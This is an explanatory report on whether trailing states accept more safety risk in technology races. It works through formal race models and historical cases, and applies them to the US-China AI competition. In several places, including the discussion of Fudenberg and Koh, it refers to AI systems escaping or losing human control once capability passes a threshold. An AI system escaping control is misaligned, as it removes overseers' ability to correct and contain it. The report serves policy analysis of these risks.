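# Does falling behind in a technology race make states accept greater safety risk?

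## The question, and when a shortcut pays

A technology race between states is a contest to be first to build or use something that would give the winner a lasting military, political or economic advantage. Speed and safety can conflict because tests and precautions take time, and they may also make the finished technology less powerful. The atomic bomb is the standard example. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, recall that physicists who met in secret at Berkeley in 1942 considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. The calculation that raised this fear turned out to be flawed, but some worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared a German one.

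Many people conclude from cases like this that a trailing state will skip precautions it would take if it were level or ahead. In this report, the *leader* is the state or developer with the most advanced capability in a race, and a *laggard*, or trailing state, is a competitor with less advanced capability. A *shortcut* means building or deploying a technology before completing the precautions or tests that would make it safer, in order to gain speed or performance. A *disaster* is a harmful accident or loss of control that a shortcut causes.

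The claim matters now mainly because of artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads and China follows. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) described the American dispute in September 2026. President Trump opposed any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted development paced so that safety measures could keep up, but he also wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, since falling behind could bring its own risks. Neither position settles how a state behaves once it is behind, and there are two competing predictions about that.

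One argument is that a state that expects defeat has little to lose by gambling, so it should accept dangers that a comfortable leader would refuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this argument to AI, suggesting that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

The other prediction is that a laggard waits and copies what has worked. The leader runs the failed experiments, and its discoveries spread. A Lawfare article gives the example of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Some observers call China's AI strategy "fast follow", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows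 down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead calls it "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding behind someone else. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American frontier and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The second figure is based on limited evidence about how much one model gains from training on another's outputs. It also measures only how much copying helps developers keep up. A developer can copy and still skip its own safety tests, and ChinaTalk mentions evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out.

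### Willingness, ability and total risk

Arguments about the danger from lagging states often treat three questions as one: whether a lagging state is more willing to take risks, whether it is able to cause a disaster, and whether its position makes the whole race more dangerous. Evidence about one may not help answer the others.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied willingness to take risks in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice added to that player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and a separate measure of risk preference did not predict their choices. The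 finding is tentative because both preregistered hypotheses failed, and the effect of position emerged only in a later exploratory analysis, where it was statistically significant in one specification (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Even if the effect holds, it concerns only willingness, since neither player could bring ruin on the other.

Whether a laggard can add to the danger depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology that may at some unknown point destroy the profits of both. The probability of that event at each moment depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If the real danger is of this kind, a laggard adds none by reaching stages the leader has already passed, however eager it is. Fudenberg and Koh have in mind cases such as an AI system that escapes control once it passes some threshold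 of capability. The assumption fits less well where harm depends on how carefully each owner builds and runs its own equipment. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, as Stafford and colleagues note, and such escapes can also happen at laboratories that are not the world's most advanced.

Total risk also depends on how the leader responds to the laggard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out one such response for developers who believe their own safety work is better than their rival's. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of D, and a developer gives itself a 90% chance of keeping the technology under control and its rival 70%. Going first is then worth an extra 0.2 × D to that developer, on top of any profit, because it believes its rival would be more likely to lose control. This value depends on the developer's beliefs,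 and both sides may believe they are the safer one. A laggard can therefore make a race more dangerous without taking any shortcuts, if the leader expects it to take one and hurries to preempt it.

### A rule for when a shortcut pays

A simple calculation shows when a competitor would want to take a shortcut, given a value for each outcome. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assigned 1 to a competitor's own successful project, 0 to a disaster and 1 − e to a rival's success. The letter e stands for *enmity*, meaning how bad a rival's victory is for the competitor, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The rule below uses the payoffs from Stafford and colleagues, which are one point lower: 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

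Let w be the competitor's chance of winning without the shortcut and v its chance of winning with it. Let d be the probability of disaster that the shortcut adds. The expected payoffs are:

- without the shortcut: −(1 − w)e
- with the shortcut: −d − (1 − v − d)e

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives (v − w)e − d(1 − e), so the shortcut pays when

**(v − w)e > d(1 − e).**

The term v − w on the left is the additional chance of winning from taking the shortcut, and e is the pain of losing, which each additional win avoids. On the right, d is the added chance of disaster, and 1 − e is how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary defeat. Any risk of disaster that exists whether or not the competitor takes the shortcut appears in both lines and cancels out. Because v includes only races that end in victory, it already accounts for disasters that wipe out a likely win.

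If enmity is 0.6 and the shortcut adds an 11% risk of disaster, the right side is 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.044. With enmity at 0.2, it rises to 0.11 × 0.8 = 0.088. The table compares three competitors at both levels of enmity.

| Competitor | w | v | Left side at e = 0.6 (must exceed 0.044) | Left side at e = 0.2 (must exceed 0.088) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.030, declines | 0.010, declines |
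| Capable laggard | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.120, accepts | 0.040, declines |
| Distant laggard | 0 | 0.03 | 0.018, declines | 0.006, declines |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any real race, and Stafford and colleagues chose the 0.11 for one of their examples.

The capable laggard accepts the shortcut because it raises its chance of winning by twenty percentage points, compared with five for the leader and three for the distant laggard. It is no more drawn to danger than the others, since all three competitors weigh the same risk in the same way. The leader also has less room to improve. With an 11% chance of disaster, it can win at most 89% of the time, and at an enmity of 0.6, no competitor that already has a better than 82% chance of winning can gain enough from the shortcut to justify it. The idea that a laggard has little to lose is right about this limit on the leader.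 But the distant laggard has even less to lose, and it declines because the shortcut barely raises its chance of winning.

Enmity can change any of these answers. With the other numbers fixed, the capable laggard takes the shortcut once e passes about 0.35, the leader once it passes 0.69, and the distant laggard once it passes 0.79. At e = 1, any gain in the chance of winning justifies any risk. Armstrong and colleagues mention but set aside enmity above 1, where a competitor would prefer the disaster to its rival winning.

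These values are officials' judgments, and officials of the state in front, here the United States, can hold high ones too. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a reprint of the Lawfare article, quotes Vice President JD Vance's fear that an American pause could leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between an AI system's aims and human ones. A political leader may also put e higher than the country would, because defeat would end a career or a regime. This motive underlies what political scientists call gambling for resurrection.

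Waiting and copying change w in the rule. Suppose the capable laggard could raise its chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.20 by letting the leader make the mistakes and then imitating the result. The shortcut, which still yields 0.25, now adds only five percentage points, so the left side falls to 0.030 and the laggard declines the shortcut. The two predictions therefore rest on different values for a laggard's chance of winning if it stays careful, which researchers can in principle estimate.

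*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Two states each choose between pausing the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause, and racing would be a "suicide mission" for the laggard. If the laggard considers it less bad and sees a small chance to overtake, it races while the leader pauses. Near parity, both race if they consider a catastrophe less bad still relative to the prize. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage and how bad the states consider a catastrophe to be. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and a choice between only two policies is a crude picture of what governments do, but the model produces both predictions from one set of assumptions.

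Being behind thus doesn't predict by itself whether a state will accept more risk. It also matters how far behind the state is, how bad losing would be, and who bears the harm. A *shared risk*, such as accidental nuclear war, falls on all competitors, while a *private risk* falls only on the competitor that takes the shortcut. Stafford and colleagues give an example of private risk from the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets.

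The capable laggard's shortcut harms the leader more when the risk is shared than when it is private. At an enmity of 0.6, the shortcut raises the laggard's expected payoff by 0.076. If the risk is shared and the leader feels the same enmity, the leader's expected payoff falls by 0.23, because the leader loses the race 25% of the time instead of 5% and suffers the disaster 11% of the time. If the risk is private, the leader's payoff falls by 0.12. A shared risk therefore gives the leader a stronger reason to act before the laggard does.

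A disaster can also harm people whose losses the decision-maker ignores. If a government expects to lose 0.7 in a disaster instead of 1, because foreigners or powerless citizens would bear the rest, the right side of the rule falls to 0.11 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.011. All three competitors in the table, including the leader, then take the shortcut at an enmity of 0.6.

### Being behind, and being poor or badly governed

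States that trail in a technology often differ from the leader in other ways. They may be poorer, have weaker regulators, or have governments that punish people for reporting bad news. Any of these could cause accidents even in a state that was ahead.

In Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security blamed the Chernobyl nuclear disaster on a flawed reactor design, operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling". A state can have all of these problems without being behind in a race. They expected AI accidents in China for similar reasons. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley pointed to a loose safety culture, a long history of mishandled crises and an official habit of erasing disasters from public memory. She connected these with public optimism about AI,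 saying that about 80% of Chinese people were more hopeful than worried, compared with about 35% of Americans. She also spoke of Beijing giving up safety for "speed and supremacy", which could describe a state rushing to catch up or an ambitious state in any position. These are two American analysts' judgements from 2023, and even if they are all correct, they don't show that being behind made China careless.

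Poverty can make a state more willing to take risks even when it has no rival. Fudenberg and Koh draw on economic research into the value of life, in which the risk of death a person will accept for higher consumption depends on how much better their current standard of living is than death. By the same reasoning, a poor state might accept dangers for the sake of growth that a rich one would refuse, even while leading the race.

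Each of these causes affects a different part of the rule. Position changes w and v, the chances of winning. Poverty changes how bad a disaster looks compared with the life people already have. A weak regulator raises d, often without the government's knowledge, and when the government doesn't know, the resulting accident doesn't reflect a decision to gamble. Autocracy can mean that fewer people's losses count in the decision.

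The most direct way to isolate the effect of a state's position in the race is to follow one state as it falls behind or catches up while its income and institutions stay roughly the same. Comparing states with similar incomes and institutions but different positions would also help. A trailing state's accident record is not enough on its own, because the state may have been just as careless in technologies where it led, in which case the record is evidence about its institutions.

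## When a close rival makes the leader cut safety

The leader in the earlier table declined the shortcut because it would probably win anyway. If a close rival could overtake a careful leader, the leader is less likely to win without the shortcut and has more to gain from taking it. In several formal models of technology races, most of the danger comes from leaders cutting safety for this reason.

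### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As before, a team receives 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success.

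A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking more risk. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.5 but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out what the teams would choose by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

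The answer depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. Its safety level is then

**s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),**

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the denominator is 2, so each team's safety is half its capability. A team with capability 0.4 chooses safety of 0.2, and a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8.

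The weaker team cuts safety more because it is less likely to win, and a cut does harm only if the team making it wins. This is a mathematical version of the argument that a laggard has little to lose. A small cut raises both teams' chances of winning by the same amount, since an unknown rival is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. But if µ is 2, the team at 1.6 beats a random rival 80% of the time and the team at 0.4 only 20% of the time, so the weaker team's cut is less likely to do harm.

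When these two teams meet, however, the weaker one scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the stronger one 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. The stronger team wins, so its choice alone determines the chance of disaster, which is 20%. The weaker team's plan would have brought an 80% chance of disaster, but that team loses and never carries it out. The same holds for any pair, because the formula always gives the more capable team the higher score. A weak team's plan is therefore dangerous only if that team is the leader because all its rivals are even weaker.

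### How the gap sets the leader's safety

Now suppose every team can see every other team's capability. The leader can work out from the runner-up's choices how much safety it can maintain without losing its lead. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the two teams and s the leader's safety.

- If the runner-up doesn't try to overtake, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. The runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
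- To match the leader's score, the runner-up must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. If it then wins, its expected payoff is s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at

**s = Δ/e,**

again up to a maximum of 1. With more safety than this, the leader would tempt the runner-up to overtake. With less, it would run a risk that it doesn't need to run in order to win.

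At an enmity of 1, a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which carries a 70% chance of disaster. The runner-up could catch up only by giving up all safety and causing a certain disaster, which at this enmity is as bad for it as losing. With a gap of 1.2, the leader is completely safe. Lower enmity also helps. At an enmity of 0.6, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can keep its safety at 0.5. To match it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

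The leader would lose if it were more careful than this. For example, with full safety and a gap of 0.3, it would lose to a runner-up with safety of 0.69. So the laggard makes the race dangerous by being close enough to threaten the leader, even though it builds nothing dangerous itself.

A narrow gap hurts the laggard too. At an enmity of 0.6, widening the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.4. The laggard loses the race in both cases, but it is better off with the wider gap because the leader can be more careful.

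### Whether rivals should know where they stand

Revealing capabilities can make a leader either safer or more reckless. At an enmity of 1, a leader with capability 1.6 that knows only its own capability accepts a 20% chance of disaster, whatever its rival's capability. That chance falls to zero if the leader learns that its rival is at 0.4, but rises to 70% if it learns that its rival is at 1.3.

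Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all possible pairs of teams and concluded that information usually makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give a one-in-three chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if both teams know both capabilities. The chance is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because each then expects to win half the time and has a lot to lose by cutting safety. They noted exceptions when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking (low µ). At an enmity of 0.2 and µ = 0.5, for example, the formulas give a 72% chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 35% when they are public.

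These results assume that the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. In their model of two states, the chance of winning is

**1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),**

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the race's *decisiveness*, meaning how much a small performance lead raises the chance of winning. If m is zero, the result is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues used.

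Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by cutting safety. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, and to 73% when m is 10. In the rule from the previous section, a higher m corresponds to a larger v − w.

Low decisiveness also gives the laggard a real chance of winning and carrying out its riskier plan. If the two teams with safety levels of 0.8 and 0.2 raced at m = 2 without changing their choices, the weaker one would win about 23% of the time and the overall chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 34%. But they would change their choices, because cutting safety would now improve their chances of winning by less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this weaker incentive to cut safety usually outweighs the laggard's better chance of winning, so less decisive races are usually safer.

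Whether public information makes a race safer also depends on decisiveness. When states know each other's positions, most of the danger comes from near ties. As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly restore safety because a small lead no longer wins the race, while distant rivals know they are far apart and already have little reason to cut it. States that don't know their rival's position restore safety more slowly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer when it was below. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies to bitter races in which a small lead is enough to win.

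Nobody can measure decisiveness (m) directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test despite fears that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and we can't tell from this case which one made it accept the risk.

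Their Cold War examples show how much a state's behaviour depends on what it believes about its position in the race. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built up its own force quickly, as though it were behind. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union four. The space race is closer to the case of a small and visible gap. President Eisenhower had given little priority to speed before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Afterwards he pushed the delayed American programme forward, and a test launch failed that December.

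These examples are better evidence of haste than of safety shortcuts. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the missile race as risky mainly because the United States built so many weapons, which isn't the same as skipping tests on them. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't show how often it predicts correctly.

A leader can also cut safety because its rival is less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies tend to mind a disaster less than democracies do, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy therefore chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. The mechanism is the same as before, since a rival willing to run more risk can threaten the leader from further behind.

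### The number of competitors

Extra competitors can add to the pressure to cut safety, whatever their rank. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with private information and an enmity of 1, a team with capability 1.6 chooses safety of 0.8 against one rival but only 0.32 against four. If capabilities are public, more teams always make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are private, extra teams also have an opposing effect, because the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster then falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

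Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level ability. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which makes AGI more likely to cause disaster when it arrives. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. This can happen even when no firm is behind. If a government sees several developers neglecting safety, the cause could therefore be the number of developers rather than their positions in the race.

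### A leader that can pause

In all the models so far, competitors choose their level of safety once, but in practice they can watch each other and adjust it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

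In the model, knowledge about safety advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1 and outside either firm's control. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that existing knowledge makes safe. If the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. If it is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that depends on the size of the gap, and the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

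Under some conditions, the firms can follow a pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The laggard always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until the threshold or the laggard catches up. If the leader is exactly at the threshold, it can instead advance at the threshold's speed. Once the firms are level, they restrain themselves together unless they are already too far above the threshold.

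The laggard's haste adds no risk while it is behind, because risk depends only on the more capable firm's position. Catching up shortens the time the leader must wait and increases the laggard's profits, so racing is sensible for the laggard until it draws level.

Whether the leader will pause depends on what it gives up. In the model, a firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's. Slowing from full speed to the threshold's speed costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth if it slows alone. If both slow, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because each also benefits from its rival's slower progress. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the *effective hazard*, a constant risk that would be as bad for a firm as the changing risk it faces by racing from the threshold:

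| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not |
| Between the two costs | 0.5 to 1 | Both pacing and racing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The middle row matters most here because the leader's choice in that case depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard is at 0.10. If the laggard will also restrain itself once it catches up, the leader slows down and the race becomes permanently safe. If the laggard will keep racing regardless, slowing down until it catches up earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader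 therefore races, accepting a continuing risk of disaster instead of no risk for a gain of only about 1.5%.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar situation in their model of a pause on superintelligence. Both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described similar positions in January 2026, each saying he would favour a pause if his competitors paused too.

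Information about rivals can help sustain restraint when competitors can respond to it. Suppose firms can hide new models for a time L before releasing them. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race unseen for that long and gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. With g = 0.5, a delay of 0.4 gives it a lead of 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, and they suggest that outside evaluators could help by reporting on unreleased models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that learns its rival is close can only cut its safety further, because competitors have no chance to agree on restraint or respond to a breach.

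Even here, faster information isn't always better. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that can't restart once they stop and that fear their rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If that fear is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. If the fear is moderate, speeding up monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast monitoring removes this problem.

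### When a laggard's own system is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues' model and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both suggest that a trailing competitor endangers others mainly through its effect on the leader. This result follows partly from their assumptions. In the first model, only the winner's project can cause a disaster, and in the second, only the more capable firm's position matters.

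Even in the second model, if the leader pauses and the laggard passes it, the laggard then creates the risk. Pacing avoids this because the laggard also has reason to stop once it catches up. But a laggard that is less concerned about a disaster may continue, as it can in Roussel and colleagues' model.

A weaker system could also be dangerous if its owner knows less about safety. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same threshold, as though all safety research were public. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how to verify restraint in AI development, instead gives the laggard a "safety yield" that is half the leader's in its main scenario. If the leader can control systems up to level 10 and the laggard only up to level 6, a laggard at level 8 is unsafe even though a leader at level 9 is safe. The leader could reduce this danger by sharing its methods, if the laggard used them.

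Each owner's laboratories add to the total risk of escapes like the Soviet ones mentioned earlier. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that high-containment biology laboratories have about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, ten laboratories with 50 full-time workers each would have about five infections a year, regardless of which laboratory did the most advanced research. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus that caused the 1977–78 influenza epidemic came from a research laboratory.

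AI fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption if the danger comes from systems more capable than anyone knows how to contain. But if a system escapes because its owner skipped known precautions, a laggard can cause the disaster with a system like one the leader has already built safely. The leader's safety record would then be weak evidence that the laggard's system is safe.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for danger from the loser's system by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. If the leader wins with a safety level of 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.2, overall safety is 0.8 when only the winner's level counts. It falls to 0.65 when the loser's level has a quarter of the weight and to 0.5 when it has half.

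The states then cut safety further, because a state that slows down to take precautions now gets only part of the benefit when its rival's carelessness can still ruin the outcome. In the simulations, the chance of disaster rises steadily as the loser's safety has more effect on the outcome. High enmity does more damage when that effect is large and the race is decisive.

Even in this version, a weak state that expects to lose may choose full safety if enmity is low enough, because its own precautions now improve the outcome when its rival wins. States of moderately high capability then take the most risk, and they are also more likely to win. A laggard's weaker system can therefore be a direct danger, depending on enmity and the laggard's chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues add that the laggard might deploy a risky technology before the leader does.

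## When the laggard itself takes the shortcut

A laggard has a reason to deploy early if its weaker technology could still win the race. Stafford and colleagues study this situation in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and find that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader, depending on the enmity between the rivals and how well the laggard's technology works. The paper is a preliminary draft from November 2022. Articles by Fernández Domingos and Han and by Fudenberg and Koh, published in July and September 2026, still cite that version.

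### How the race works

Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully and so gain a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In every period, each state either waits or deploys. A state that deploys can use the strongest version its knowledge allows (*full deployment*) or a version one level weaker that it understands better (*partial deployment*). A state at level 1 has no weaker version, so it must either wait or deploy fully. After each period, every state below level 3 moves up a level with probability α.

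President Eisenhower faced a similar choice between performance and safety. He let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order. This made a quick defence more likely, but he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war.

Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or have no effect, in which case the race continues. The model uses these probabilities:

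- δ0 is the chance that a full deployment causes a disaster.
- δ1 is the smaller chance that a partial deployment causes one.
- σ1 and σ2 are the chances that deploying a level 1 or level 2 version has no effect. σ2 is smaller than σ1.

A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. It wins the race, or has an even chance of winning if both states get there together. Waiting therefore gives a state some chance of winning safely. The payoffs are again 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

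If both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version takes effect first, and the other takes effect only if nothing happens. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, and the leader cuts its safety just enough to stay in front, so the laggard never deploys. Here the laggard gets a chance to win if the leader's attempt has no effect or the leader chooses to wait. The laggard may also catch up through lucky research.

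Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Both can deploy a level 1 version, but the leader's disaster risk, δ1, is lower than the laggard's, δ0, because the leader understands the technology better. The laggard is more dangerous because it has no safer version to deploy and has less to gain from waiting.

### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Stafford and colleagues' Proposition 2 compares a *gap* (the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1) with a *tie* (both at level 2). It concerns the total chance that the race ends in disaster, which depends on enmity multiplied by the performance of level 1 technology, e(1 − σ1). Performance here means the chance that a deployment has any effect, so it includes disasters as well as wins. For some threshold τ:

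- if e(1 − σ1) is at or below 2δ1, neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk;
- if e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, a tie is riskier;
- if e(1 − σ1) is above τ, a gap is riskier.

The proposition holds if partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment is moderately risky, and research progress is either slow enough or fast enough. The threshold τ lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1.

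The lower threshold follows from the earlier rule for shortcuts, (v − w)e > d(1 − e). If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of winning. If one of them makes a single partial deployment, its chance of winning rises by (1 − σ1)/2 − δ1, and it adds a disaster risk of δ1. The rule then becomes e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1. If e is below 2δ1/(1 − σ1), a tied state does better by waiting for level 3.

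The same rule gives an approximate value for τ. If a laggard is almost certain to lose by waiting, w is close to zero. A full deployment wins with probability 1 − σ1 − δ0 and causes a disaster with probability δ0, so the rule becomes e(1 − σ1) > δ0. The exact threshold differs slightly because, while the laggard waits, it might catch up or the leader might cause a disaster.

In their main example, Stafford and colleagues set δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. They also require a more capable version to have a better chance of winning, which limits σ1 to between 0.85 and 0.89 and performance to between 0.11 and 0.15. The lower threshold is then 0.02, and τ must lie between 0.02 and 0.15. Solving the model gives a τ of about 0.11, which matches the approximation. The paper shows which situation is riskier but not by how much, so the percentages below come from solving its equations.

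| Enmity (e) | Performance (1 − σ1) | e(1 − σ1) | Laggard's choice in a gap | Total disaster risk, gap | Total disaster risk, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.084 | Waits | 6.73% | 6.76% |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.126 | Deploys | 40.7% | 6.76% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.108 | Waits | 7.77% | 7.80% |

With these numbers, a tie is at most slightly riskier than a gap in the cases shown, because the leader makes partial deployments in both. But once the laggard starts deploying, a gap is about six times as risky as a tie. With other numbers, a tie can be riskier than a gap by a wider margin, as in an example below where the total risk is 8.7% in a tie and 3.7% with a gap.

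### The frustrated but capable laggard

In the third row of the table, each of the laggard's attempts has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. The laggard still deploys because it considers defeat nine-tenths as bad as disaster. If disaster counts as a loss of 1, the chance of avoiding defeat lowers its expected loss by 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027. The risk of disaster raises it by only 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011, because disaster is only 0.1 worse than defeat. Stafford and colleagues call this laggard frustrated but capable.

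The laggard in the last row feels the same enmity, but its technology is a little worse. An attempt has only a 1% chance of winning, which adds 0.009 to its expected payoff, while the risk of disaster still subtracts 0.011, so it waits.

Risk-taking is therefore low for a state that is level with its rival, high for one that is behind but could still win with a shortcut, and low again for one that is too far behind. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those who are level can hope to win without cheating, those far behind give up, and a runner between them might win, but only by cutting a corner.

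The model's basic version has only one size of gap and treats a state as "far behind" when its technology performs badly, so this hump doesn't come from moving one state further and further back. The number of years between two states may therefore be a poor guide to the danger. A state several years behind could still be tempted to take a shortcut if older technology can win, while a state a few months behind might have no reason to if only the newest technology works.

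The enmity needed for a shortcut also varies with the technology. At a performance of 0.14, the laggard in the table deploys only if enmity is above about 0.79. In another example from Stafford and colleagues, level 1 technology has a performance of 0.5, and a laggard with an enmity of only 0.3 deploys as long as full deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster.

### Why the leader may deploy early too

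The laggard's willingness to deploy can push the leader to take more risk. In the second example, Stafford and colleagues set σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05 and α = 0.25. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and full deployment has a 16% chance of causing a disaster. If the leader expects the laggard to wait, its expected payoff is about −0.11 from partial deployment and −0.17 from full deployment, so it chooses partial deployment. If it expects the laggard to deploy, the payoffs are −0.27 and −0.18, so it chooses full deployment.

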